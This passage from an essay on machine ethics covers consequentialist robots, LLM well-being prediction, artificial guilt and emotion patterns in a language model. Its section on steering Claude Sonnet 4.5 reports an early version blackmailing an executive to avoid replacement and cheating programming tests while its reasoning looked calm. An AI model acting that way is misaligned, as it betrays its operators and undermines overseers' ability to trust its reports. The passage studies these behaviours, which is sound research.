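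The verdicts that consequentialism counts as right may also differ from the ones people reach. A machine that maximised expected utility would push the stranger off the footbridge, at least if only the deaths counted, and most people would not. A machine that did better by the consequentialist standard might therefore do worse at replicating ordinary moral judgement.

### A standard and a way of deciding

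In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales distinguished utilitarianism as an account of what makes acts right from utilitarianism as a procedure for deciding what to do. A driver who calculated the expected utility of every turn of the wheel would soon crash, so by the utilitarian standard she ought to drive by habit. Stenseke notes that the classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard rather than a strict procedure.

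Peter Railton developed the point in "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984). In his example, Juan's wife, Linda, works in another city. One week she seems low, and he makes an extra trip to see her, although the fare could have helped pay for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton allows that the trip may have been wrong by the consequentialist standard. But someone who could coldly cancel it might do less good over a lifetime than someone with Juan's affections, so a consequentialist can have reason to be the kind of person who sometimes acts wrongly.

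A consequentialist machine need not work out the consequences of each decision as it acts. In a hospital, it could follow a rule against lying to patients, if following the rule led to better results than judging each case separately. This would make the machine easier to build in one way but harder in another, because somebody would have to find out which rules have the best results by predicting and adding up the effects of thousands of decisions.

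Sympathy may well be part of the best procedure for a human carer, who might notice less and give up sooner without it. That wouldn't mean a machine needs sympathy, because any procedure with equally good outcomes would meet the consequentialist standard equally well.

### The arithmetic and what comes before it

Jeremy Bentham's version of utilitarianism counts only pleasure and displeasure. He proposed a calculus for estimating them. CCCOnline's *Bentham’s Act Utilitarianism* lists some of its factors, including how intense a pleasure is, how long it lasts, how certain and distant it is, and how likely it is to lead to others.

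*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program that performs a simplified version of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian calculation and is named Jeremy after him. The user enters each possible act and the people it would affect. For each person, the user chooses one of five ratings, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. Jeremy converts the ratings to numbers from 2 to –2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies each rating by its likelihood, adds up the results for each act, and displays the act with the highest total, or acts if they tie.

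Suppose the carer rated the comforting lie "somewhat pleasurable" for the patient and "very likely" to be so. It would score 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If he rated the honest postponement "somewhat pleasurable" but only "somewhat likely", it would score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and Jeremy would recommend the lie. If he then remembered that she might find out in the morning, and changed the lie's rating to "very displeasurable" and "somewhat likely", the lie would score –2 × 0.5 = –1, and Jeremy would recommend the postponement instead.

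Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of Jeremy could follow the theory at least as well as a person with the same data, because it would calculate strictly, be impartial and consider every possible act. But getting the data is most of the difficulty. Jeremy's user has to think of the options, predict their effects and estimate how much each person would enjoy or suffer. A machine working without a user would have to do all of this itself.

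### Predicting outcomes

The robot with a "consequence engine" did some of its own predicting. In Winfield, Blum and Liu's *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), the robot is a small wheeled machine that shares an arena with other robots standing in for human beings. Every half-second, a computer simulated about 30 moves that the robot could make, each of them 10 seconds into the future, and estimated the danger to everyone. The researchers illustrate the method with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole, and a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

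| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot makes the move that is least dangerous for the person. If every move is equally safe for the person, it makes one that is safe for itself. In the example, it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person before she reaches the hole. The robot puts the person's safety first instead of adding the two scores together, so its rule is not quite utilitarian. In the tests with one stand-in for the person, the robot prevented the fall every time.

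According to a comment that Robohub quotes, if consequences matter at all in moral deliberation, a robot that estimates them can attend to one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't choose the right act all things considered. But the robot made its predictions in a very simple world. The researchers told it where the hole was, a tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the stand-in only drove forwards and avoided collisions.

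Prediction gets harder when events have many causes. Computer scientists often represent causes as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events that depend on it. In Stenseke's trolley example, public holidays affect how many operators are at the station. Staffing, holidays and the weather affect how stressed the operators are, and staffing and stress affect the chance of a runaway trolley. A computer can quickly calculate the probability of the last event in a single chain of causes, but when the causes can form any pattern, exact calculation is intractable, and good approximation is in general intractable too. Designers can simplify the network, but the simplified version may misrepresent what causes what.

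The carer also can't observe everything that matters, such as whether the patient has already guessed the result. A machine in his position would have to keep track of how likely each hidden possibility was and choose some acts for what they would reveal. It might ask the patient what she was worried about, even if the question did her no good. Stenseke cites proofs that finding the best strategy for such problems is intractable in general when the number of steps is finite, and undecidable when it is infinite.

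One practical alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players of Go, but on a hospital ward some of the actions they tried would hurt people. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that reinforcement learning also implicitly builds in a crude form of hedonistic act utilitarianism. Both involve maximising a total, but the designers of a program choose what to reward. They could reward it for keeping promises, which a hedonist would not count as good in itself.

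Even a perfect model of the hospital would leave out nearly all the effects of what the carer does. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Ordinary acts can also have enormous effects, because a small change in people's timetables can change which children they conceive, and those children and their descendants affect other people. If rightness depends on all these effects, nobody has much idea which acts are right.

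Hilary Greaves replied in "Cluelessness" (2016) that many of these cases are harmless. Helping someone across the road might lead to a disaster in 300 years, but so might not helping. We have no reason to think either more likely, so these possibilities cancel out when we compare expected utilities. She thinks other cases are more troubling, because we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Saving many children's lives, for example, may change the size of future populations, and people disagree about whether that would be good or bad.

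The carer's choice looks like a case of harmless cluelessness. Cluelessness affects people as much as machines, so it does not show that a machine would be worse than a person at consequentialist reasoning. It does limit testing, because an examiner can check whether a machine chose well on the evidence it had, but nobody can check its choices against all their effects.

Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, answers the related complaint that a consequentialist machine would need to be almost omniscient by arguing that people can be consistent consequentialists, although they are further from omniscience than a machine. Della Foresta suggests that a machine could use shortcuts, such as concentrating on its immediate surroundings and heavily discounting distant effects. These shortcuts are sensible but would change some verdicts. A machine doctor that discounted distant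 effects might prescribe too many antibiotics, because its patients would feel reassured today and resistant bacteria would mostly harm other people later.

### Searching the options

Stenseke also considers how hard the problem would be if prediction took no effort. With an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan's outcome, an agent choosing one of 30 possible acts would have to consult it 30 times. If the agent may perform one or two acts, it has to check 30 single acts and 435 pairs, for a total of 465 plans. If it may perform any number of them, it has to check 1,073,741,823 plans.

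These figures don't account for the order of the acts. Telling the patient her result and then ringing her daughter is different from ringing the daughter first. If order matters, plans of up to two acts need 900 checks instead of 465, and the number of plans of any length rises to roughly 7 followed by 32 zeros.

Winfield's robot avoided this explosion by comparing single destinations. That worked well until the researchers added a second stand-in, which headed for the hole at about the same time as the first. The robot saved at least one of them in 58% of the 33 runs. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) reports that it rescued one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14, although there was time to save one. He found the reason on the videos. The robot sometimes "dithers", setting off towards one stand-in and then turning round when it detects that the other is in danger too.

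The robot's controller kept no record of what it had been doing, so it could abandon a rescue it had already started. Each turn may have looked best at the time, but together they were worse than choosing either stand-in and carrying on. A rule to finish any rescue already under way would probably have saved more stand-ins. This is a small example of Bales's distinction, since recalculating the best act every half-second was a poor procedure by the standard of saving lives. Winfield considered programming a rule for choosing between the two stand-ins but decided against it, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule.

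The result also qualifies Della Foresta's claim that consequentialism always gives an unambiguous right action. In the example, a third vehicle is about to hit a self-driving car with five people inside on a crowded motorway. A second self-driving car, with one occupant, runs itself off the road to make room for the first. The totals identify a single right action here because one person is harmed instead of five or more, but equal totals would not. Jeremy can list the acts tied for best and let its user choose, but a robot that acts alone needs a way to pick one and stick to it.

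### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Jeremy got its utilities from its user, and Winfield's robot scored danger by a method its designers had chosen. To choose between the patients by itself, a machine would have to know that success would do the frightened patient 50 units of good rather than 40, measured on the same scale as the 10 units it would do each of the others.

Economists have a standard way of measuring the strength of one person's preferences. They give her best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, they find the gamble between best and worst that she considers equally good. If that gamble has a 0.7 chance of the best outcome, the outcome in between has a utility of 0.7. This measures the strength of her preferences relative to one another but doesn't fix the size of the unit, because multiplying all her utilities by ten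 would not change any of her choices. So we can't tell from the patients' choices whether the frightened patient's units are the same size as anyone else's.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi thought that people compare the well-being of different people through what he called imaginative empathy. I imagine being in your position, with your tastes and history instead of mine, and consider how good or bad it would be. He thought this was legitimate because human minds work in basically the same way, so differences in what people enjoy come from differences in their biology and experience. Alvin Goldman proposed a mechanism in "Simulation and Interpersonal Utility" (1995). I pretend to be in your circumstances and observe how strongly I react. This is a reliable guide only if your mind reacts much as mine does.

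If Harsanyi and Goldman are right, consequentialists need empathy as a source of knowledge. The carer's sympathy isn't part of what makes his act right, but without it he might not know whether to write down 50 or 40. Rosenqvist similarly argues, in a dissertation on hedonistic act utilitarianism, that the right kind of sensory imagination makes our intuitions about thought experiments more trustworthy. A machine without feelings couldn't run Goldman's simulation, which depends on having them.

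Empathy is an unreliable way to measure suffering, however, as Sheri's case suggests. A machine might do better with cognitive empathy alone. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, accept that people must have had similar emotions to empathise, but doubt that a machine would need emotions to take suffering into account.

They may be right, because someone who simulates another person's mind assumes, without establishing it, that the other mind is like their own. A machine could similarly assume that the people it deals with have minds like one another's. It could then infer that two similar patients who describe and show their fear similarly are about equally afraid. Unlike the carer, the machine cannot remember how bad fear is compared with an hour of boredom, but it could use reports from people who have experienced both, much as a doctor who has never had a kidney stone learns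 from patients how the pain compares with childbirth. Véliz would say that such a machine did not understand what it was measuring. That may be a good reason to deny that it is a moral agent, but its estimates could still be accurate.

### Predicting how satisfied people are

The ETHICS benchmark, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, included an early attempt to train language models to estimate utility. It contains pairs of short scenes, with a human ranking of which is more pleasant for the person in them. A model assigns the scenes utilities u₁ and u₂, which imply a probability of 1/(1 + e^(u₂ – u₁)) that the first is more pleasant, and training adjusts the model to make these probabilities fit the rankings. The best models of the time, now long out of date, ranked about four-fifths of the ordinary pairs correctly and about two-thirds of a harder set. A utilitarian also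 needs to compare how much two people with different tastes would gain, but a model could do well on this test without making such comparisons.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) have since tested models on real people's reports in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, using survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four models facts about a person, such as income, health and employment, and asked them to predict how that person had rated their life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points. Simple regression, which fits a weighted sum of the same kinds of facts to other people's survey answers, had an average error of 1.37. The comparison favours regression because it had learned from those answers, but the models' extra error of up to 0.43 points is about as large as the effect of losing a job or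 getting married on life satisfaction.

The models' errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. The models also underestimated how much satisfaction varied between countries, even though their inputs included where each person lived. Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, but the models predicted almost the same slope everywhere. A utilitarian machine that relied on them to distribute money might underestimate how much good the money would do where people need it most.

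Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, ran a similar test with six newer models and 93,901 people in 66 countries. The models predicted broad patterns well. Each step up a ten-step income ladder was associated with 0.22 more points of satisfaction in the survey and 0.24 to 0.28 more in the predictions, and the models correctly predicted that satisfaction varies more among the poor than among the better off. But they understated the spread of satisfaction within income groups by 24% to 60%.

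Some of this compression comes from the task, which was to give the single most likely answer for each person. If most people with a certain profile say 7 and a few say 2, the most likely answer is always 7, so the predictions omit the few unhappy people. Powdthavee found that regression also compressed the spread, and concluded that predictions like these are not reliable substitutes for human data, especially when the extremes matter. The extremes matter a great deal to a utilitarian, because the least satisfied people often have the most to gain.

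High accuracy can hide the same problem. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports that language models predicted life satisfaction with 93.74% accuracy in a Danish government survey of 19,000 people. They scored only 73.21% on a measure that gives every category of answer equal weight, however common it is. The gap suggests that they did much worse on the less common answers, presumably those of dissatisfied people.

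These results come from questionnaires, but a robot carer could ask a patient how she felt and watch how she reacted, instead of guessing from her income and marital status. Her answer would still not settle how her welfare compares with someone else's, since one person may rate a life at 7 that another would rate at 5.

### What a correct total can leave out

Many philosophers think a machine could still reach the wrong verdict even if it overcame these difficulties and its totals were always correct. Suppose the carer had promised his free hour to the two lonely patients, and staying with the frightened patient still scores 25 against 20 after counting the others' disappointment and any loss of trust. A duty theorist would say he should keep his promise anyway, because he owes them the hour.

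A consequentialist could count a broken promise as a bad outcome in itself. But then the carer ought to break one promise whenever doing so would stop two colleagues from breaking theirs, and a duty theorist would deny this too. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), traced the problem to adding up gains and losses across different people. A person can sensibly accept a bad afternoon for a good evening, because the same person experiences both. But when a utilitarian offsets one person's loss against another's gain, the person who loses may get nothing in return.

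Anderson and colleagues gave up Jeremy's theory for a similar reason, since it could permit killing one person to save five. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, such as keeping promises, making amends and avoiding harm. A stronger duty can override any of them. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, but the researchers had a program called MedEthEx learn this from cases where ethicists agreed.

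MedEthEx advises on whether to accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It rates each option by how far it prevents harm, does good and respects the patient's autonomy. In one case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The researchers classed accepting his decision as correct, although a calculation based only on his welfare would probably favour trying again. After training on four such cases, the program had a principle that covered the other 14 possible cases.

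A machine built on duties would need information about what people had promised, what they had consented to and what wrongs they had done. These facts are often easier to discover than the effects of an act ten years later, which a consequentialist machine might need to predict. But the duty-based machine would also need a way to decide which duty should give way when duties conflict. Della Foresta rejects a Kantian design mainly because it has no way of ranking them, so the machine might have no answer. MedEthEx avoids this problem for only one kind of dilemma, and it can learn only from cases on which experts agree. A consequentialist machine has a similar but less obvious problem, because somebody has to decide how to weigh fear against pain before it can add up the effects.

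An Aristotelian virtue theorist would also care why the machine acted. If it stayed with the frightened patient because the total came to 25, it would have done what a kind person might do, but without kindness. Estimating her fear more accurately would not change that, because on this view the compassion has to be the carer's own.

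## Machines with working substitutes for fear, empathy and guilt

If a carer lies to a patient, guilt may lead him to tell her the truth later and to hesitate before lying to another patient. Engineers have tried to build functional emotions that influence a machine's behaviour in similar ways, and researchers have found some possible examples in a language model that nobody designed to have them.

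### A guilt score for military robots

Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons includes an "ethical governor", which checks each planned attack and blocks any that would break the laws of war. In one simulated mission, the governor stopped an unmanned aircraft from firing on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. A separate component, the "ethical adaptor", responds after an attack has gone wrong. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) presents the adaptor as a model of guilt, chosen partly because guilt tends to improve how people behave afterwards.

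They began with a formula from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck for how likely a person is to feel guilty:

ln(P / (1 – P)) = a × (β – θ)

P is the probability of feeling guilty, β (beta) is the situation's power to provoke guilt, θ (theta) is the person's threshold, and *a* is a weight for the situation. When β equals θ, the person has an even chance of feeling guilty. Arkin and colleagues kept the right-hand side but used it to set an amount of guilt instead of a probability:

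guilt added = a × (β – θ)

After the robot fires, it assesses the damage and compares it with what it predicted. If the damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to the robot's guilt score. The design also allows criticism from human operators to raise the score. To calculate β, the adaptor multiplies each of four kinds of damage by a weight and adds up the results:

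| Damage | Weight |
|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The researchers picked all these numbers arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism could work.

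In their simulation, an unmanned helicopter on a mission of medium importance carried guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. The bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a nearby building. The adaptor treated each wrong prediction as an error of one level. With no casualties on the robot's own side, and with θ in effect set to zero, it added

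0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. The guilt score of 57.75 was enough to switch off the bombs, so the helicopter attacked its next target with missiles. More civilians died, which raised the score to its maximum of 100, and the adaptor switched off every weapon. The helicopter could still have flown reconnaissance. During a mission the score can only rise, unless an operator overrides it.

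Only 1.5 of the 57.75 points came from the two deaths. The same bombing on a mission of high importance would have added 38.5 points. If the robot had predicted both deaths, and the target had been important enough to allow them, its guilt would have risen by at most 1.5 points. Many soldiers would feel at least as guilty about deaths they had foreseen as about deaths they had not, but Arkin and colleagues wanted only unintended effects to cause guilt.

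The adaptor works much like penalty points on a driving licence, which add up until the driver has to stop driving. Like guilt, it makes the robot less likely to repeat the harm, but it doesn't lead the robot to apologise or repair anything. The robot's future guilt score is also not factored into its decision to fire, whereas the trustees seemed to return money to avoid feeling guilty. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that could add new prohibitions, but had not built it. They also state that the robot has no inner sense of guilt.

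They had no usable model of compassion. They argued that a robot which strictly obeys the laws of war shows compassion, because those laws already protect civilians and the wounded. But a soldier who spares civilians only because he fears a court martial obeys the same laws, and we wouldn't call him compassionate.

In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hopes to extend the work to empathy, sympathy and remorse in robots that look after children and old people. He also warns that artificial emotions encourage people to get attached to machines. It is unclear whether the US Department of Defense ever meant to use the military version. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers on such projects get little or no feedback, although the department was still talking to him.

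### When guilt pays

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) used a guilt score with a threshold to study whether guilt could help a population of simple programs cooperate. Pairs of programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each program gained 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1. A program that felt "guilty" about a betrayal punished itself by giving up some points. Programs tended to copy strategies that scored well, so those strategies spread.

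Three of the strategies explain most of the results. An unfeeling betrayer always betrays and never feels guilty. A reformer betrays in the first round, incurs a guilt penalty, and cooperates from then on. A guilty repeat offender betrays in every round and incurs the penalty each time.

In one version of the model, players capable of guilt felt it after every betrayal. Unfeeling betrayers took over however large the penalty for guilt was, because they outscored reformers. Over ten rounds against a reformer, an unfeeling betrayer gains nothing in the first round and 2 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 18. The reformer loses 9 points, plus the penalty for its guilt.

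In the other version, a program felt guilty only if its partner had cooperated or had shown guilt too. A reformer therefore carried on betraying an unfeeling betrayer, and neither gained anything. The outcome then depended on how much guilt cost. From the payoffs that Pereira and colleagues give, the scores over ten rounds against a reformer are:

| Cost of guilt | Reformer | Guilty repeat offender | Unfeeling betrayer |
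|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 13 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 7.9 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | –1 | –82 | 0 |

A guilt penalty of 0.5 was too small to stop repeat offenders from profiting, and they came to dominate the reformers. When the penalty was 10, a single lapse cancelled everything a reformer gained from cooperating, and betrayers without guilt did better. Reformers did well when the penalty was 1.1.

Guilt that depends on a partner's guilt further reduces a program's payoff, because the program has to check for it. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, included this reduction and placed the programs in networks where each one interacted only with its neighbours. Guilt-prone strategies then dominated over a wider range of payoff reductions than when every program interacted with every other. Even programs whose guilt didn't depend on their partners could survive,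 by forming clusters that protected them from exploiters.

These simulations suggest a reason to give machines something like guilt, but also a danger in doing so carelessly, since others could exploit a machine that always made amends. Pereira and colleagues treat emotions as strategies, without a body or any subjective feeling. The programs' guilt is also narrower than human guilt. The only wrong they can do is betray their current partner, so if two reformers cooperated to rob a third party, the robbery would not trigger guilt in either of them.

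### Learning from other people's distress

Arkin's team decided in advance what would count against the robot. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) proposes a robot that would learn this for itself, partly by watching people. In the paper's main example, the robot sees one person hit another, who cries out in pain.

The robot would need a basis for treating anything as good or bad. Balkenius and colleagues would give it an artificial physiology, with simulated hormones and internal variables that matter to its functioning. On top of this they would build four simple emotions. Hope is the expectation of something good and fear the expectation of something bad. Frustration and relief follow when the expected event doesn't happen. In their model, the value of the robot's emotional state after an event is

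value of what happened – value of what the robot expected

Suppose the robot expects a scolding worth –5 and receives a mild remark worth –1. The result is –1 – (–5) = 4, which is relief. Shame and pride work like fear and hope, except that the robot expects a social punishment, such as contempt, or a social reward, such as praise.

When the robot sees the victim cry, it lowers the value it gives to hitting, just as it would if it had hit the victim itself. This is close to Blair's account of how a child learns not to hit others. The robot would also have to work out who caused the harm, learn what different actions lead to, and infer other people's goals so that it could help them. Balkenius and colleagues claim that robots with these abilities would be "true moral agents" within the scope of their experience, and that the abilities lay the foundation for guilt and compassion.

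That claim goes well beyond the design, which they had not tested as a whole in a robot. Shame, as they define it, depends on expecting other people to disapprove, so a robot carer would have no reason to feel it after telling a lie the patient would never discover. Guilt is supposed to work even when nobody will find out, but they do not model it separately.

A robot that learns from people's distress can also learn the wrong lesson. The frightened patient may cry when the carer says that her results are in, and relax if he says there is no news. If the robot learned only from her immediate reaction, it would learn to lie. Balkenius and colleagues want it to learn the longer-term effects of its actions too, which would help if it saw her again in the morning. They accept that the robot's morality would depend on who brought it up, and that it would struggle with wrongs that have no visible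 victim, such as flying a flag upside down in a community where that is a serious insult.

Other researchers think a machine needs a body it could lose. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors and having them keep their own bodies in working order, as living things do. They thought this might give a machine something equivalent to feelings and a reason to care what happened. In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued that a machine with only cognitive empathy would tend to behave like a sociopath. They wanted artificial agents to be vulnerable and to respond to other people's suffering through that vulnerability.

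A vulnerable machine might meet part of Véliz's demand that a moral agent know what harm is like, if its damage reports felt unpleasant to it. Vulnerability alone would not make it kind, and many people behave worst when they are frightened for themselves. A machine that could be harmed would have a reason to protect itself, but it would need some further mechanism to make harm to other people matter to it.

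### Emotion patterns in a language model

Language models have no bodies, but they are trained on a great deal of text about fear and guilt. A model can usually predict a character's next action better if it tracks what the character feels. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for evidence of such tracking in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

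They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "afraid", "guilty" and "calm". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded the long list of numbers that each layer of the network produced as it processed the text. They ignored the start of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear. For each emotion, they then calculated

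pattern = average activity for that emotion's stories – average activity across all the emotions

Finally, they removed the parts of each pattern that also varied a lot in unemotional text. They could then measure how strongly any new text produced the pattern for, say, "guilty".

The patterns responded to situations as well as to emotional words. In one test message, written to evoke guilt without naming it, a user had missed their mother's birthday, and she had found out that they were at a party. Messages of this kind mostly produced the expected pattern. Another test varied only the amount of the painkiller Tylenol that the user claimed to have taken. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

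Only the dose changed between prompts, so detecting frightening words could not explain the difference. In a variation, the user said they felt great and asked for help getting more. The pattern for "terrified" was still stronger at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, so the model was not just reflecting the user's mood. It had combined the dose with learned information about the drug, which resembles the appraisal of danger in human fear.

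The study is also relevant to empathy. When the user's emotion differed from the one that would suit a reply, the emotion patterns at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before the model's reply. The "loving" pattern, however, grew stronger before the reply in every case. The model therefore seems to represent what the user feels separately from the tone of its own response. Representing the user's emotion is a form of cognitive empathy. Affective empathy would be more like the user's sadness carrying over into the model's own state, and a warm reply doesn't require that, just as a carer can comfort someone without becoming sad.

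The evidence on guilt is thinner. The "guilty" pattern makes words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed" more likely, so it may not separate guilt from shame as psychologists do. The forgotten birthday example tests whether the model recognises a user's guilt. A closer test of functional guilt would be to strengthen or weaken the "guilty" pattern after the model has done something wrong, and measure whether the model becomes more or less likely to admit the wrong and put it right.

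### What happens when researchers change the patterns

A pattern could track emotion without affecting what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for an effect by steering, which means adding a pattern to the network's activity, or subtracting it, and watching how the model's behavior changes.

The researchers first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities started with equal scores, the model would then choose the altered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and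 about 15% with "hostile".

The more important experiments concerned misconduct. The model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that the company was about to replace it. It also found compromising information about the person in charge of the replacement. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the model used blackmail in 22% of trials without steering. The model tested was an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says the released version rarely does this.

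Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to 0%.

Other patterns had less obvious effects. A moderate increase in "angry" led to more blackmail, but a large increase led the model to reveal the secret to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" also led to more blackmail, which fits the idea that fear can restrain a person before they act. But desperation is also a response to threat, and it made blackmail more likely. A designer who wanted a machine to have something like fear would therefore have to specify which kind of response to threat it should have.

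Anthropic reports similar results for programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model kept failing, peaked as it considered cheating, and faded once a cheat had passed the tests. Strengthening the pattern increased cheating, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. In some cases the steered model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical while it cheated, giving no sign of the state that made cheating more likely. These cases count against Moor's view that a robot's justifications would be good evidence of its ethical competence.

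The patterns also affect sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. This is a risk for any machine with a substitute for empathy, because a state that makes it respond warmly to the frightened patient might also make it more likely to tell a comforting lie.

Like stimulating a brain with an electrode, steering can show that a pattern changes behaviour, but not how much the pattern contributes when nobody interferes. The evidence is stronger here because the "desperate" pattern also rose without steering before the model chose to blackmail or cheat, and because different patterns changed the model's behaviour in different ways. However, the study covered only one model, and the company that made the model carried it out.

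### Whether the patterns are emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for what they found, and stress that this does not imply any subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross think even "functional" is too strong. In their view, an emotion has two main functions. It interprets a situation in light of what matters to the individual, and it reorganises how the individual processes information and responds.

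Goldenberg and Gross object that the patterns are too consistent. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, and brain scans have not found a reliable signature for each emotion. To them, a fixed "afraid" pattern therefore looks more like the concept of fear than like fear. Finding the patterns does prove little, because averaging over 1,200 stories will produce a pattern for almost any concept. Sofroniew and colleagues say the same method could extract many others, such as hunger. But Goldenberg and Gross also accept that a machine's emotions need not take the same physical form as ours. If so, variation in human brains doesn't show that a machine's fear would have to vary too.

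Goldenberg and Gross's objection about reorganisation is more serious. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up their decisions and prepares them to act, and these changes last as long as the episode does. A language model runs the same fixed sequence of calculations for each piece of text, so Goldenberg and Gross conclude that its emotion patterns influence the next word only as any other feature of the context would.

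Fixed calculations can still have flexible results. In a language model, a mechanism also called attention determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the current one, and this weighting changes with the content. Researchers could measure whether strengthening "afraid" concentrates the weighting on the source of danger. Goldenberg and Gross say that no such narrowing occurs, but they cite no measurements. They would accept that a model had emotions if it showed sustained changes of this kind across several processes. They compare this with a frightened crowd, which can have a collective emotion without having a single body.

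Duration is also a problem for the functional view. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant. The patterns mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current stretch of text. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent her grief, and may then return to representing emotions relevant to the assistant's own part in the conversation. The model can look back at earlier text, which could give some continuity, and the "desperate" pattern did build up over several failures in the programming tasks. That is more like an episode of emotion than a single reaction, but it is much briefer than the distress of a carer who still regrets a lie a week later.

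A novelist can represent a character's despair without feeling it, and the assistant in a chat is also, in a sense, a character that the model has learned to write. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Unlike a character in a novel, though, the assistant can affect the real world. If the model controls an email account, for example, what the assistant writes may actually be sent. Whether the desperation belongs to the model or the character therefore matters little to concerns about conduct, but it matters a great deal to whether anyone is actually feeling desperate, which steering experiments can't settle.

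### What this changes in the philosophical arguments

These findings bear most directly on the claim by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that machines have no attitudes such as desires and so cannot act for reasons. Claude's "desperate" pattern responds to the model's situation and changes the model's behavior, which meets much of what Semler's functional account of desire requires. Arkin's guilt score also responds to the robot's situation, but much more crudely. Neither is a desire to do what is right, and a machine could have many functional emotions and still be as indifferent to morality as the sociopathic soldier.

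A sentimentalist would look for disapproval. The closest thing to it in the study is the "angry" pattern, which grew stronger when a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, poorer users who spent heavily. This looks like anger on other people's behalf, and Vaidya, who thinks anger needs no feeling, might count it as real anger. But the pattern might have helped the model identify the request as harmful, or might only have accompanied that conclusion.

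Researchers could use steering to try the test of Hume's view that is hard to carry out on people. They could weaken "angry" and related patterns, check that the model still understood who would be hurt and how, and see whether it still condemned the request. If it did, its judgements would not depend on those patterns. If it stopped, a sentimentalist would have evidence that moral judgement can depend on a state that functions as disapproval, though the model might feel nothing.

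Véliz's argument is largely unaffected, because none of these studies shows that a machine has felt anything. Sparrow's argument about remorse is unaffected too. The operators of Arkin's robot can cancel its guilt with an override, but nobody could cancel Adam's remorse if he came to regret his decision about his father.

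## Tests of moral judgement in language models

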